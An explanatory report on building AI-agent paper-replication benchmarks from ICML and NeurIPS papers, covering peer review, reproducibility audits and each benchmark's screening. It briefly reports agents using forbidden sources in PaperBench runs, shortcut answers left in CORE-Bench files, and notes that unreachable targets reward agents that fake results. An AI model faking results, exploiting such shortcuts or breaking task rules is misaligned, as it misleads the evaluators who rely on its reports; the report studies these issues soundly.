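# Published conference papers as a source of AI research replication tasks

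## What a paper replication task is

In a paper replication task, an AI agent runs experiments to reproduce a published result. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a command line over many steps, without a person guiding each one. Research groups collect these tasks into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule, to measure how much of AI research a model can do alone. Many of the papers come from two yearly conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

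### How a conference paper comes about

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review complete papers on a fixed calendar. ICML 2026 took full papers until January 28. Its tentative timetable for reviewers set March 12 as the deadline for reviews, March 24 to April 7 for author replies, and April 30 for decisions. Review is double-blind, meaning reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. Many reviewers are authors themselves, because nearly every submission has to name one qualified author who will review for the conference. An area chair oversees each paper's reviewers and discusses the paper with them before the decision.

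A conference publishes accepted papers in its proceedings. Traditionally, most authors present a poster, a smaller group present spotlight posters, and a few give talks, called orals. ICML made attendance optional in 2026 but kept equivalents of spotlights and orals. Some benchmark builders use only papers with these distinctions.

ICML and NeurIPS limit the length of a paper's main text. ICML allows eight pages at submission and nine in the final version, while NeurIPS allows nine at submission. Neither counts references or appendices, so the settings needed to rerun an experiment are often in an appendix.

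ICML encourages authors to submit code and considers availability in its decisions, but does not require it. An outsider who wants to check a paper may therefore find all, some or none of its artifacts, which are the code, datasets and trained model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) that authors can release alongside it.

### Reproduction and replication

An agent's task depends heavily on whether it has the authors' code. Reproduction means obtaining a paper's reported result with the authors' code and data, while replication means obtaining it with new code written from the paper. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) makes the same distinction, and *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor et al., 2024) uses the term "computational reproducibility" for reproduction.

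Other papers use these terms more loosely. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate papers in the sense just given, but also uses "reproduce" for rerunning the agent's own finished code on a clean machine. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls every successful attempt a reproduction, even when the original authors released no code and the agent had to implement the whole method.

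The distinction affects what we can conclude from a success or a failure. If the authors' code contains a bug, a reproduction will usually still return the published number, while a replication might expose the bug. But a replication can also fail because the paper leaves out a setting that the authors thought too obvious to mention, and that failure is hard to distinguish from a mistake by the agent.

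### One task taken apart

Salunkhe and colleagues explain their benchmark through a NeurIPS 2025 paper, and the example shows the parts that any such task needs.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SharpZO*, work with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP can sort images into classes by comparing each image with a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Prompt tuning improves the sorting by adjusting a small set of numbers attached to that text (512 of them in this case) and leaves the model itself alone. The usual way to tune is backpropagation, a pass backwards through the model that yields the exact direction of improvement but needs more memory than small devices have. SharpZO uses forward passes only. In a first stage it samples many candidate prompts and moves its search towards those with lower error, with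 a deliberate disturbance added so that the search favours regions where small changes to the prompt do little harm. In a second stage it estimates the direction of improvement from two forward passes:

g ≈ [L(w + μu) − L(w − μu)] / (2μ) · u

Here w stands for the prompt's numbers, L for the error, u for a random direction and μ for a small step. The full method also masks out some components of u. Yang and colleagues claim that this two-stage procedure beats earlier methods that use only forward passes, and they support the claim with results on 11 image datasets and several versions of CLIP.

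An agent only has to hit a target, which consists of one particular result and the tolerance that counts as success. Salunkhe and colleagues choose the configuration in the paper that needs the least compute but still establishes the central claim. For SharpZO, the target was 79.42% accuracy on the test images of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs sorted by land use. The configuration uses 16 labelled training images per class ("16-shot") and the version of CLIP whose image encoder is ViT-B/16.

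The tolerance is the error margin the authors state, or 5% of the reported value if they state none. Yang and colleagues report 79.42% accuracy for SharpZO without an error margin, so any accuracy from about 75.4% to 83.4% would pass. The best rival on the same dataset and network, ZIP, reached 74.19% when Yang and colleagues reran it. A SharpZO run at 75.5% would therefore pass even though its lead over ZIP would shrink from 5.2 points to 1.3. The agent does not have to run ZIP or any other rival, because the target is a single value. A pass confirms SharpZO's score on one dataset, but the comparison with other methods, which is the paper's main point, still rests on the published figures for those methods.

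The agent receives the paper's source text, any supplement the authors filed with the conference, verified links to the released artifacts, and the target's metric, value and dataset. It does not receive the pinned configuration and has to work that out from the paper, which gives detailed settings for each dataset in an appendix. SharpZO belongs to the tier that Salunkhe and colleagues call Run, where code, data and weights are all public. But the weights they verified are CLIP's own, so the agent presumably still has to do the prompt tuning.

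Computing time is granted in H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an hour on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated that the SharpZO target needs 0.07 H100-hours, about four minutes. They converted this from the 12.7 minutes that Yang and colleagues report for EuroSAT on an older A100 chip. SharpZO took those 12.7 minutes to reach an accuracy that all the compared methods could attain, and it may need a different amount of time to reach 79.42%. The difference matters little here because the smallest grant in the benchmark is 8 H100-hours, more than a hundred times the estimate.

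The last part is the grader. RECLAIM uses a judge, a language model that grades an attempt by reading the run's logs and output files and tracing each reported number back to the command that produced it. The SharpZO paper shows why comparing numbers would not be enough. With a different image network, ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues report 80.77% on EuroSAT, well inside the tolerance around 79.42%. An agent that ran the wrong network could therefore get a passing number, and only a check of the configuration would catch the mistake.

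### How much the agent receives

Benchmark builders differ most visibly in how much of the paper authors' work they give the agent. Siegel and colleagues give the most in CORE-Bench, which covers 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science. The agent gets the authors' code and data and answers questions about the output, such as a network's test accuracy after its tenth round of training. At the easiest of three levels, the agent also gets the output of a completed run and only has to find the answers in it, which tests reading comprehension more than reproduction. At the middle level, it gets a recipe that builds the right software environment. At the hardest, it has the authors' instructions file and must install everything and find the right command itself. The correct answers come from the builders' own runs of the code, not from the paper, so a wrong number in the paper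 would go unnoticed. Siegel and colleagues accept this because they set out to measure whether agents can get research code to run. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have effectively saturated the benchmark.

Kim and colleagues built their benchmark, AutoExperiment, by removing functions from the working code of four papers. They chose 85 functions, averaging 26 lines, that the experiments cannot run without. For each task, they replaced one to five of these functions with lines that raise errors. The agent gets the rest of the code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with all numerical results removed. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report figures within 5% of those from the original code. The best model they tested, from early 2025, passed 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 9.6% of those with two.

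The AutoExperiment paper presents the number of functions removed from a paper's code as a scale from reproduction to replication, but the far end seems some way short of replication. Four papers have 85 functions between them, or about 21 each, so even with five missing the agent keeps most of the core functions, the project layout and the exact command to run. Deciding how to organise an experiment is part of replicating a paper, and AutoExperiment mostly leaves it out.

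PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues, gives the agent one of 20 ICML papers and an addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities. The agent has to replicate the paper's empirical contributions as a whole, which is a much wider goal than in RECLAIM. It may browse the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication of the paper. Agents used a forbidden source in 10 of the 646 runs, and those runs scored zero. The agent must write all the code, plus a script that runs everything from start to finish. The graders then copy its work to a fresh machine and run the script, which helps them tell computed results from numbers that the agent typed in. A judge scores the attempt against a rubric, a tree of criteria that the agent never sees. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 individual criteria.

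Salunkhe and colleagues object that in all these designs the builder decides in advance what code is available, either by withholding it or by choosing only papers whose code works. RECLAIM gives the agent whatever the authors released. Besides the Run tier, it has a Retrain tier, where the weights are missing and the agent must train the model, and a Reimplement tier, where the code is missing and the agent must write it.

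Agents work without the authors' code in both PaperBench and the Reimplement tier, but the papers may differ. PaperBench bars agents from using the authors' code, if any exists, whereas papers in the Reimplement tier have no public code. Authors who never published their code may also have described their methods less carefully, or worked on problems where releasing code is harder. A difference between scores on the two benchmarks could come from these differences between papers as easily as from the agents.

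### Why builders use papers, and what they hope to learn

Anyone who designs a hard task for an agent has to know the right answer, and for research tasks, finding it takes a lot of work. Siegel and colleagues argue that the tasks should be realistically difficult, yet building the benchmark has to be much easier than solving it. Published papers partly solve this problem, because experts have already chosen a goal that other experts thought worth pursuing, done the work, and published the result. Starace and colleagues estimate that replicating one of the papers they use takes a human expert at least several days, so a builder who had to invent and solve problems of that size would produce few tasks.

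A builder who wants to grade more than one number saves less work. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the replicated paper's authors.

Conferences also supply new papers every year. Salunkhe and colleagues drew their tasks from a collection that holds 3,414 papers from NeurIPS 2025 alone, and they designed RECLAIM so that others can rebuild it each year from new conferences. A new paper is less likely than an old one to have been in a model's training data. Public competitions have begun to use new papers too. Hugging Face's *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors* for ICML 2026 invites people to have their agents reproduce that year's papers, with a leaderboard for the results.

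Some builders want the scores to inform decisions about safety. Starace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reason that agents able to replicate machine learning papers on their own could speed up AI research, and that this calls for care. They propose using PaperBench in three companies' frameworks, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. It would measure model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine learning research and development for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Salunkhe and colleagues likewise describe reproduction as an ability that a self-improving AI system would need.

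These proposals assume that results on tasks taken from conference papers apply to research inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The benchmarks do not test this assumption. In the SharpZO task, other people had already come up with the idea, picked the dataset and found that the method works. The agent knows from the start which number it should reach, and the estimated computing time is minutes on one chip. Some work in a frontier lab may be like that, but some surely is not. Every choice a builder makes, from the conference to the compute limit, removes some kinds of work from the task population, the pool of work from which the tasks come. What a score means for the frameworks depends on which kinds of research remain.

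## Choosing a venue: what peer review selects and what it does not check

A builder who draws tasks from ICML or NeurIPS leaves the first round of selection to the conference's reviewers. At ICML 2026, that round removed nearly three quarters of submissions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article about doubts over conference papers, reports 23,918 submissions, and 陈 (2026), in *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*, counts 6,352 acceptances.

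Other work is never submitted. Researchers write up only part of what they do, and companies keep some of their results private. According to 机器之心, many of the important advances in large language models no longer appear as papers.

### What reviewers reward

ICML asks reviewers to rate each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Soundness covers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the methods suit the question. Presentation covers the writing and how well the paper is related to earlier work. Significance covers whether the problem is important and whether other people are likely to use or build on the work. Originality covers new insights, methods, tasks, theory or data. NeurIPS reviewers assess much the same qualities.

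The reviewer then gives an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. A 5 ("accept") requires high impact on at least one sub-area of AI, or somewhat lower impact on several areas. A 4 ("weak accept") is for solid work that others will probably build on but that has weaknesses, such as limited evaluation. ICML tells area chairs to accept papers that are technically sound, well written, useful to some part of the community and not redundant with earlier research. The last condition probably excludes the most work, since much of what a research group does repeats earlier work with small changes.

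A paper can be original without introducing a new method. ICML tells reviewers that insight gained by evaluating existing methods is equally valuable, so a careful comparison study can be accepted. In 2024, the year the papers in PaperBench appeared, ICML used a single "contribution" rating that combined the importance of the questions, the originality of the ideas or their execution, and the value of the results to the community.

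Reviewers have to judge whether the experiments support the claims, so a paper that claims a new method works better needs a table showing it beating earlier methods, or baselines. This holds even though the 2026 instructions do not list comparison with baselines as a separate criterion. The SharpZO paper, for example, compares its method with earlier ones on 11 datasets. A builder who looks for a target in such a paper will usually choose the new method's row in the table, which is a result that came out well.

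### Work that seldom becomes a paper

Suppose a team spends two months improving a language model. It traces several collapsed training runs to a bug in the code that loads the data, removes duplicated documents, tries 30 learning rates, and rewrites the program that spreads the work over its chips. The resulting model is slightly better than the last one. This is research work in the ordinary sense, and a company might value it highly, but almost none of it would do well under ICML's criteria. The bug existed only in that team's code, tuning a learning rate is not original, and nobody outside the team can use the rewritten program.

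Failed runs are also hard to interpret, because a method can fail from a bad idea or a bad implementation. Authors who want to publish the failure have to rule out a bad implementation, which can take more work than the original experiment. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, recommends that the field report negative results and register experiments in advance, as other sciences have begun to do after their own reproducibility crises.

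NeurIPS has a track for evaluations and datasets, so cleaning data can lead to a paper if the result is a dataset that other people want. Infrastructure work can also lead to a paper if it contains a new technique. Most routine work of either kind goes unpublished.

Replicating a paper still involves all these activities, since the agent has to prepare data, install software, and debug its own code. This makes replication a better test of engineering than the list of paper topics would suggest. But debugging is easier when the correct result is known. If an agent gets 60% on the SharpZO task, the published result shows that something is wrong with its run. A researcher who gets 60% with a new idea has no such reference and must decide whether to look for a bug or give up on the idea.

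A builder could measure this filter in two ways. First, a research group that keeps records of its computing jobs could calculate what share of its computing hours over a few months went to jobs whose results no paper reports. A benchmark made from the group's papers could never contain that work. Second, ICML publishes the reviews of rejected papers whose authors agree to it, so a builder could draw tasks from accepted and rejected papers on similar topics and compare agents' scores. Authors who agree may not be typical, but the comparison would still give some evidence of what acceptance adds.

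### How far acceptance is chance

NeurIPS has twice tested whether two committees would make the same decisions about the same papers. In 2014 the organisers gave 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two independent committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

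These percentages look low because both committees reject most papers and easily agree on many of the rejections. If the committees disagree on 26% of papers, each accepts some that the other rejects, equal to about 13% of all papers. Each committee accepts only about a quarter of all papers, so the other committee would have rejected roughly half of those. The 2021 figures lead to the same estimate. Review at NeurIPS is therefore far from consistent, but it is clearly better than a lottery. If both committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of all papers, and about three quarters of the accepted list would have changed.

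Reviewing has probably not become easier since. Su and Su, writing as ICML's integrity chairs, say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions have grown exponentially while the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly. Some rejections have nothing to do with the paper. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the conference rejected 497 submissions in 2026, about 2% of the total, because a reviewer connected with each one had broken the rules on using language models in reviews.

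The randomness does limited harm to a benchmark, because removing half of the good papers by coin toss would leave about the same mix of topics, methods and computing needs. Preferences that reviewers share, such as a preference for original work, do change the mix. The randomness also weakens the argument that accepted papers make better tasks than rejected ones, at least for papers near the borderline.

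A benchmark builder can use only the papers that a conference singles out as orals or spotlights. ICML 2026 had 168 orals and 536 spotlights, which together make up at most 11% of the accepted papers. Starace and colleagues took all 20 PaperBench papers from these two groups at ICML 2024. Such papers have impressed several people, and a builder who spends weeks on each rubric wants the paper to matter. But the NeurIPS organisers concluded from their 2021 experiment that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Reviewers find it easier to agree that a paper is bad than that it belongs in the top 3%.

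Awards do not guarantee that a result will hold up either. *Position* (2025), which calls for conferences to publish refutations, lists top papers that reputable researchers have publicly contested. One, on privacy and dataset condensation, won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022.

Selecting only orals and spotlights mostly favors papers with high expected impact, though luck also plays a large part. The modest, narrow papers this leaves out may be closer to the everyday work that a builder wants to measure. A builder who randomly samples all accepted papers and records which were orals or spotlights can check whether agents score differently on those papers than on the rest.

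### What reviewers do not check

No question on ICML's review form for ordinary papers requires a reviewer to run anything. The highest recommendation calls for strong reproducibility, and inadequate reproducibility is one of the grounds for rejection, but in practice reviewers have to judge reproducibility by reading. Under "presentation", ICML notes that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results, but a reviewer can only estimate whether the information is enough.

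Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. According to the scale, reviewers who choose 3, "fairly confident", may not have carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Only a 5 is described as including careful checking. An area chair needs at least three good reviews for each paper, and all three could come from reviewers who chose 3.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that authors fill in reproducibility checklists at the major conferences, but reviewers rarely test the answers against the code. Reviewers pay more attention to the text, but it still contains many mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that searched published papers for objective errors, such as a wrong equation or a faulty step in a proof, and ignored novelty and importance. The papers came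 from two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports that the checker flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one error in 99.2% of papers. More than half of the errors involved mathematics or formulas. About 31% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one error that might affect how a reader should interpret the results. The NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 errors per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

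Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 checker findings they reviewed, or 83%, according to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*. The checker also misses about four in ten real errors, so the averages could be too high or too low. The trend over time is hard to interpret because papers may have become longer or more mathematical.

Most of these errors would not stop anyone from reproducing a result. If the formula in the paper has the wrong sign but the code is right, an agent with the code gets the published number and never notices the error. An agent that works from the paper alone will implement the wrong formula unless it spots the mistake. Errors that reviewers overlook therefore make replication harder than reproduction, and an agent that follows the paper exactly can do worse than one that questions it.

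### Whether anyone can obtain the results

A benchmark score is only easy to interpret if every target is reachable. If 30% of the targets are unreachable, a perfect agent would score 70%, and an agent that scored 49% would have reached 70% of the reachable targets. Unreachable targets also favour agents that fake results, since an honest agent can only fail on them.

Edward Raff made an early attempt to measure this problem and later described it in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*. He tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at their authors' code, and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. In this report's terms, these were replications. He avoided the code deliberately, arguing that if a result cannot be obtained without it, the paper may have failed to capture what made the method work, and the code may contain bugs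 that improve the result.

The study predates AI agents, and many of the papers needed little computing by today's standards. Its success rate also depends on Raff's skill and patience. Someone else might have replicated some of the 93 papers that he could not, so 63.5% is a lower limit on the share that could be replicated.

Agents have since made it possible to try thousands of papers at once. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised its public challenge on ICML 2026 papers with AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers. The challenge ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. For each attempt, participants published a logbook with the commands and results for every claim, and an automated judge checked the logbook.

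*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that the 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about a third of the papers ICML accepted. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of these papers and counted 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

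Papers had several claims each, and one easy claim was enough to put a paper in the 51%, so that figure shows less than a reproducibility rate would. One doubtful claim was also enough to put a paper in the 23%, and the same paper could be in both groups. Participants also chose their own papers, and presumably many preferred papers that looked manageable.

Money also limited the attempts. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, and had allocated all of it by July 17, two days after the start. Others had to pay for their own computing or do without. Hugging Face told agents to attempt even papers without released code. Agents could replace a paper's language model with a similar open one if the research was not about that particular model. If they could not run the real experiment, they could run a small version, as long as they labelled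 it "toy" and did not present it as a full reproduction.

Some of the small versions were very different from the original. In a logbook headed *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, one participant measured how often a model solved maths problems when it had several tries instead of one. The participant argued that this was a faithful stand-in for claims about better reasoning, because it needed neither the model's weights nor a GPU. A test like this does not evaluate the method the paper proposed, though it might reveal something about the model.

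### An audit of the orals

SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, took on fewer papers and spent more on each. On July 22, 2026, it published an audit of all 168 orals at ICML 2026. Its AI agents downloaded the code, models and data, set up the software, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper's claims one by one. Code was public for 104 papers, and SAI completed 105 reproductions.

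Only 34 papers had more than 40% of their claims reproduced, and only 8 had more than 80%. 机器之心 gives these counts out of the 105 completed reproductions (32% and 8%), while 程 gives them out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims (37% and 9%). The 92 may be the papers among the 105 that had enough claims. The difference matters little, because the median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced whether SAI required at least one, three or five checkable claims.

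程 also writes that 58 of the 92 papers can no longer be reproduced. That number is 92 minus 34, so it includes papers with a third of their claims confirmed.

Much of the shortfall came from experiments that never finished. When SAI left out those that did not run, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. The failures were mostly caused by crashes, missing files, incomplete instructions and software packages that no longer worked together. In other cases the code ran but gave different numbers from the paper.

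Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn. No agent can reproduce those results now, so including them in a benchmark lowers the highest achievable score.

Two of the discrepancies look more serious. One paper advertises a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the released model the share was 6.31%, about eight times as much. Another paper has a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but SAI found neither the judge nor any script that could have produced the table.

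SAI also estimated the cost of a full rerun at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900 per paper. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and the highest was almost $2.2 million. A $20 credit would pay for about 0.2% of the median rerun. Typical ICML papers may well be cheaper to rerun than orals, and some participants in the open challenge surely spent their own money, but the gap is so large that many of the challenge's "inconclusive" verdicts were probably due to the small budget. Benchmark builders face the same costs when they set a compute limit.

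SAI reviews research as a business, so it has some interest in showing that ordinary review misses things. It also didn't audit ordinary posters for comparison. The audit shows that selection as an oral does not make a paper's results easy to obtain, but it is still unknown whether orals do better or worse on this than other accepted papers.

### What a failed attempt shows

An agent can fail to obtain a paper's result because the paper is wrong, or because the agent made a mistake, ran out of money, lacked a file or tested something slightly different. 程 warns that failing to reproduce a paper is very different from finding fraud. It is also different from finding an honest error. One participant in the challenge reported that a claimed 18% improvement in matching photographs to places "does not reproduce at reduced scale", according to a logbook collection on Hugging Face. The improvement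 might appear only at full scale, in which case the paper's claim and the participant's report are both correct.

Abid reports that some of the falsifications agents claimed in the challenge turned out to be false after review. The conflicting results on 242 papers, where two teams tested the same paper and reached different conclusions, also suggest that agents' negative verdicts can be wrong. These papers are 11% of all those examined, but only papers with at least two attempts could produce a conflict, so the rate among those is at least 11% and probably higher.

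Other findings held up, and authors confirmed several and began corrections. Abid's examples include a flawed robustness theorem and a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that differed between the theory and the code. In another case, the authors stopped their experiments too early to see counterexamples that appeared later. In a fourth, padding tokens (filler that makes texts equally long for processing) distorted the evaluation.

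The padding error shows why a benchmark builder cannot simply divide papers into right and wrong. If padding inflated the published score, an agent can reach that score by repeating the authors' mistake, while an agent that evaluates the method correctly gets a lower score and may fail the task.

None of these studies establishes the highest possible score on a new benchmark. Each success shows that a target is reachable, so the maximum is at least the success rate. The upper limit drops only when someone shows that a target is unreachable, as with the four papers whose models are gone. Most failed attempts don't settle whether the target can be reached. Builders can narrow the range by asking a second team to retry the failures, or by writing to the authors. They can also obtain every result themselves before making it a target, as Siegel and colleagues did for CORE-Bench, though this limits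 the benchmark to papers they can get to run.

### A place for refutations

Conferences could take on some of this checking. *Position* proposes that machine learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish evidence that an earlier paper is wrong. It argues that flawed papers do lasting damage once a conference has accepted or honoured them, by drawing attention away from more careful work, giving others an incentive to exaggerate, and leading later researchers to build on results that do not hold. Refutations are at a disadvantage under the usual review criteria because they can look redundant with the papers they criticise and seldom offer a method for others to use.

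Such a track would also give benchmark builders a kind of task they mostly lack, in which an agent could receive a mix of refuted papers and papers that have held up, and have to find out which claims are true. The agent would no longer know in advance that a published number was right, so its position would be closer to that of a researcher with an untested idea. The refutations would need checking first, given how many of the agents' verdicts in the ICML challenge conflicted.

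In 2026 NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a yearly event for studies that re-examine published work, an official track of the conference. According to the challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the track has 16 papers, each of which first had to pass review at TMLR. Most re-examine a particular earlier paper. One is a critical analysis of min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word, and its title describes earlier work as exaggerated. Two earlier papers, one on interpreting a simple type of neural network and one on fairness in recommendations, each have two separate reproduction studies.

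Sixteen studies are too few to fill a benchmark, and their authors chose which papers to re-examine. But those papers would be good first candidates for tasks, because an outside team has already tried to obtain the results and published what happened.

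## Screening accepted papers for usable tasks

Many of the thousands of papers a conference accepts cannot become tasks. A theory paper may contain no experiment, and an experiment may depend on data that only one company holds. Builders remove such papers for practical and mostly sensible reasons, but every screen narrows the research that a benchmark covers. The research it excludes depends on what the builder needs from a paper, and these needs differ a good deal between PaperBench, CORE-Bench and RECLAIM.

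### Why PaperBench needed willing authors

Starace and colleagues started with all the spotlights and orals at ICML 2024 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, do the initial filtering through a series of prompts. One filter removed a paper if at least 75% of its authors had affiliations that made them unlikely to collaborate, because of "constraints involving working with commercial labs or certain countries". For example, it would remove a paper by three researchers at such a company and one academic, but a second academic would lower the share to 60% and keep the paper in.

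Starace and colleagues needed the affiliation filter because one of each paper's authors had to help with its rubric, not because affiliation affects whether an agent could replicate the paper. Two research engineers drafted the rubric, which went through several rounds of internal review before the author checked it under a formal agreement. An employee of a rival AI company probably could not sign such an agreement with OpenAI without the employer's consent. Salunkhe and colleagues did not need authors to help with grading, and RECLAIM has no affiliation filter.

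So a decision about grading determined whose research PaperBench could contain. It removes industrial work directly, while some of the other filters do so indirectly, for instance by ruling out large training runs. A paper written entirely inside a competing frontier lab would probably be excluded even if it described one small experiment in full detail. This is awkward because PaperBench is meant to inform the safety frameworks of three such labs.

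The other filters concern the paper's content. The last column below is an interpretation, since Starace and colleagues give reasons for their filters but say less about what is lost by applying them.

| Papers removed | Reason given | Research that probably goes with them |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers and pure theory | At least one contribution must involve a substantial experiment that takes real engineering to replicate | Proofs, proposals, conceptual work |
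| New software frameworks, libraries and tools | They present no new experimental results and need a different kind of replication | Infrastructure for training and evaluation |
| Training spread over several machines | Others should be able to replicate every paper on a single machine | Pretraining of large models |
| Reliance on closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude | None stated separately | Studies of the most capable models |
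| Collection or labelling of data by people | Replication should need no new participants | Human preference data, user studies |
| Too little detail | The paper must allow replication from scratch | Methods that are hard to describe fully, as well as badly written papers |
| Dependencies that are inaccessible or change quickly | All dependencies should be easy to obtain | Changes to closed models, experiments on unstable online services |

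The last filter makes an exception for papers that are still interesting if the agent replaces or drops the awkward dependency. The selection also left some room for closed models. Starace and colleagues gave each agent $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's services, in case a paper's experiments used its fine-tuning service. One of the 20 papers, *BBox-Adapter*, is about adapting "black-box" language models, whose weights the user cannot see.

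Starace and colleagues then read papers drawn at random from those remaining, looking for problems that the automated filtering had missed. This could catch papers that GPT-4o had wrongly kept, but not papers it had wrongly rejected. When a paper passed, they asked its authors to help, and they stopped once 20 of the 42 they had approached agreed. The other 22 may have refused or never replied. Authors who are confident in their results may be more willing to spend time on a rubric. If so, the targets in PaperBench would be somewhat easier to reach than those in a typical paper.

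ICML lists four of the 20 papers under the topic of large language models, four under deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network through trial and reward), three under probabilistic methods and two under robustness. Transfer learning, data-centric AI, generative models, distribution shift and general machine learning techniques have one paper each. The remaining two have broad deep learning labels. One is about neural networks that solve physics equations, and the other is about predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update.

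That is a wide spread for 20 papers, but the four on large language models prune, adapt, analyse or steer existing models, and none trains a large model from scratch. Starace and colleagues say they considered all spotlights and orals so that the benchmark would represent contemporary AI research. After the screening, it more plausibly represents experiments that fit on one machine and whose authors are free to help. They do not report how many papers each filter removed, so it is unclear how far the benchmark differs from the full set of spotlights and orals. The affiliation filter, for example, might have removed a handful of papers or half the pool.

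### CORE-Bench takes code that already runs

Siegel and colleagues wanted around a hundred papers whose results they could confirm by running the code, but checking a single paper chosen from the general literature can take a few hours. They therefore turned to CodeOcean, a website that stores a study's code, data and software environment together in a package called a capsule. Visitors can run a capsule on the site, so most of the work of making the code run has already been done.

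Siegel and colleagues started with the 5,090 capsules on CodeOcean. They limited these to three fields and two programming languages, Python and R, to see how agents' accuracy varied between kinds of research. This left 1,259 capsules from computer science, 270 from social science and 128 from medicine. They kept capsules that belonged to a publicly accessible paper and had an instructions file, as most research code does.

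Several further criteria made the tasks easier to write and grade. The code had to run with a fairly simple command, because the task description has to tell the agent in plain English what to run. The output needed clear labels, such as the name of a figure or table, so that a question could refer to it. Siegel and colleagues also required the results to vary little between runs. They rejected one capsule whose program printed a "spike probability" of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

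The remaining criteria required the code to finish in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware, the capsule to be smaller than 10 GB, and the builders to be able to reproduce the results on their own machines. The time limit and the requirement for stable results probably exclude much deep learning research, where training can take days and results often depend on random starting values.

The final set has 37 papers from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. Each of the 90 papers appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. Siegel and colleagues wanted similar numbers from each field and had far more computer science capsules to choose from, so only 3% of the eligible computer science capsules ended up in the benchmark, against 20% of those from medicine. The lower percentage is therefore not evidence that computer science code is worse.

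CORE-Bench includes only papers with a capsule on CodeOcean, so it is not a sample of machine learning conference papers, although people often discuss it alongside benchmarks that are. None of its selection criteria mentions ICML or NeurIPS. More than half of the papers come from fields other than computer science, and the computer science papers can be about any part of the subject. One question asks for the correlation between humidity and gas readings in a kitchen in autumn. A good score shows that an agent can run other people's research code, which is useful in machine learning too, but it does not show how well the agent would do on a typical NeurIPS paper.

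Restricting tasks to reproducible papers also leaves out the hardest cases. Siegel and colleagues examined the results of the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge and found that only 18 of 28 papers with both code and data were completely reproducible. In six cases, participants could not fully reproduce the results even after talking to the original authors. An agent working on CORE-Bench tasks can safely assume that the code will run, unlike a researcher who downloads someone else's code.

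Even careful screening lets some bad tasks through. After agents saturated CORE-Bench, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues studied the agents' logs (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). Among the 45 test tasks at the hardest level, they found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers and tasks that no agent could solve. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer already in a file that came with the code. Earlier agents had seldom got far enough to expose these problems. The corrected version keeps 29 of the original 45 tasks and adds ten new ones, for a total of 39.

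### RECLAIM sorts papers by what their authors released

Salunkhe and colleagues also keep papers with missing code or weights, which go into the Reimplement and Retrain tiers. They give more numbers for their selection than there are for the other two, so the effect of each step is easier to see.

The screening covered a random sample of 1,000 papers with available source text, drawn from 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers that also had a version on the preprint server arXiv. An agent built on the language model MiniMax-M2.7 read each paper, picked out its central claim and a target, and looked for the artifacts. It could search GitHub, Hugging Face and any supplement filed with the conference. An artifact counted as available only if the agent could reach it with its tools, so data behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request counted as missing. A human researcher can fill in a form,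 so this rule probably excludes some work on medical or personal data that people could replicate quite easily.

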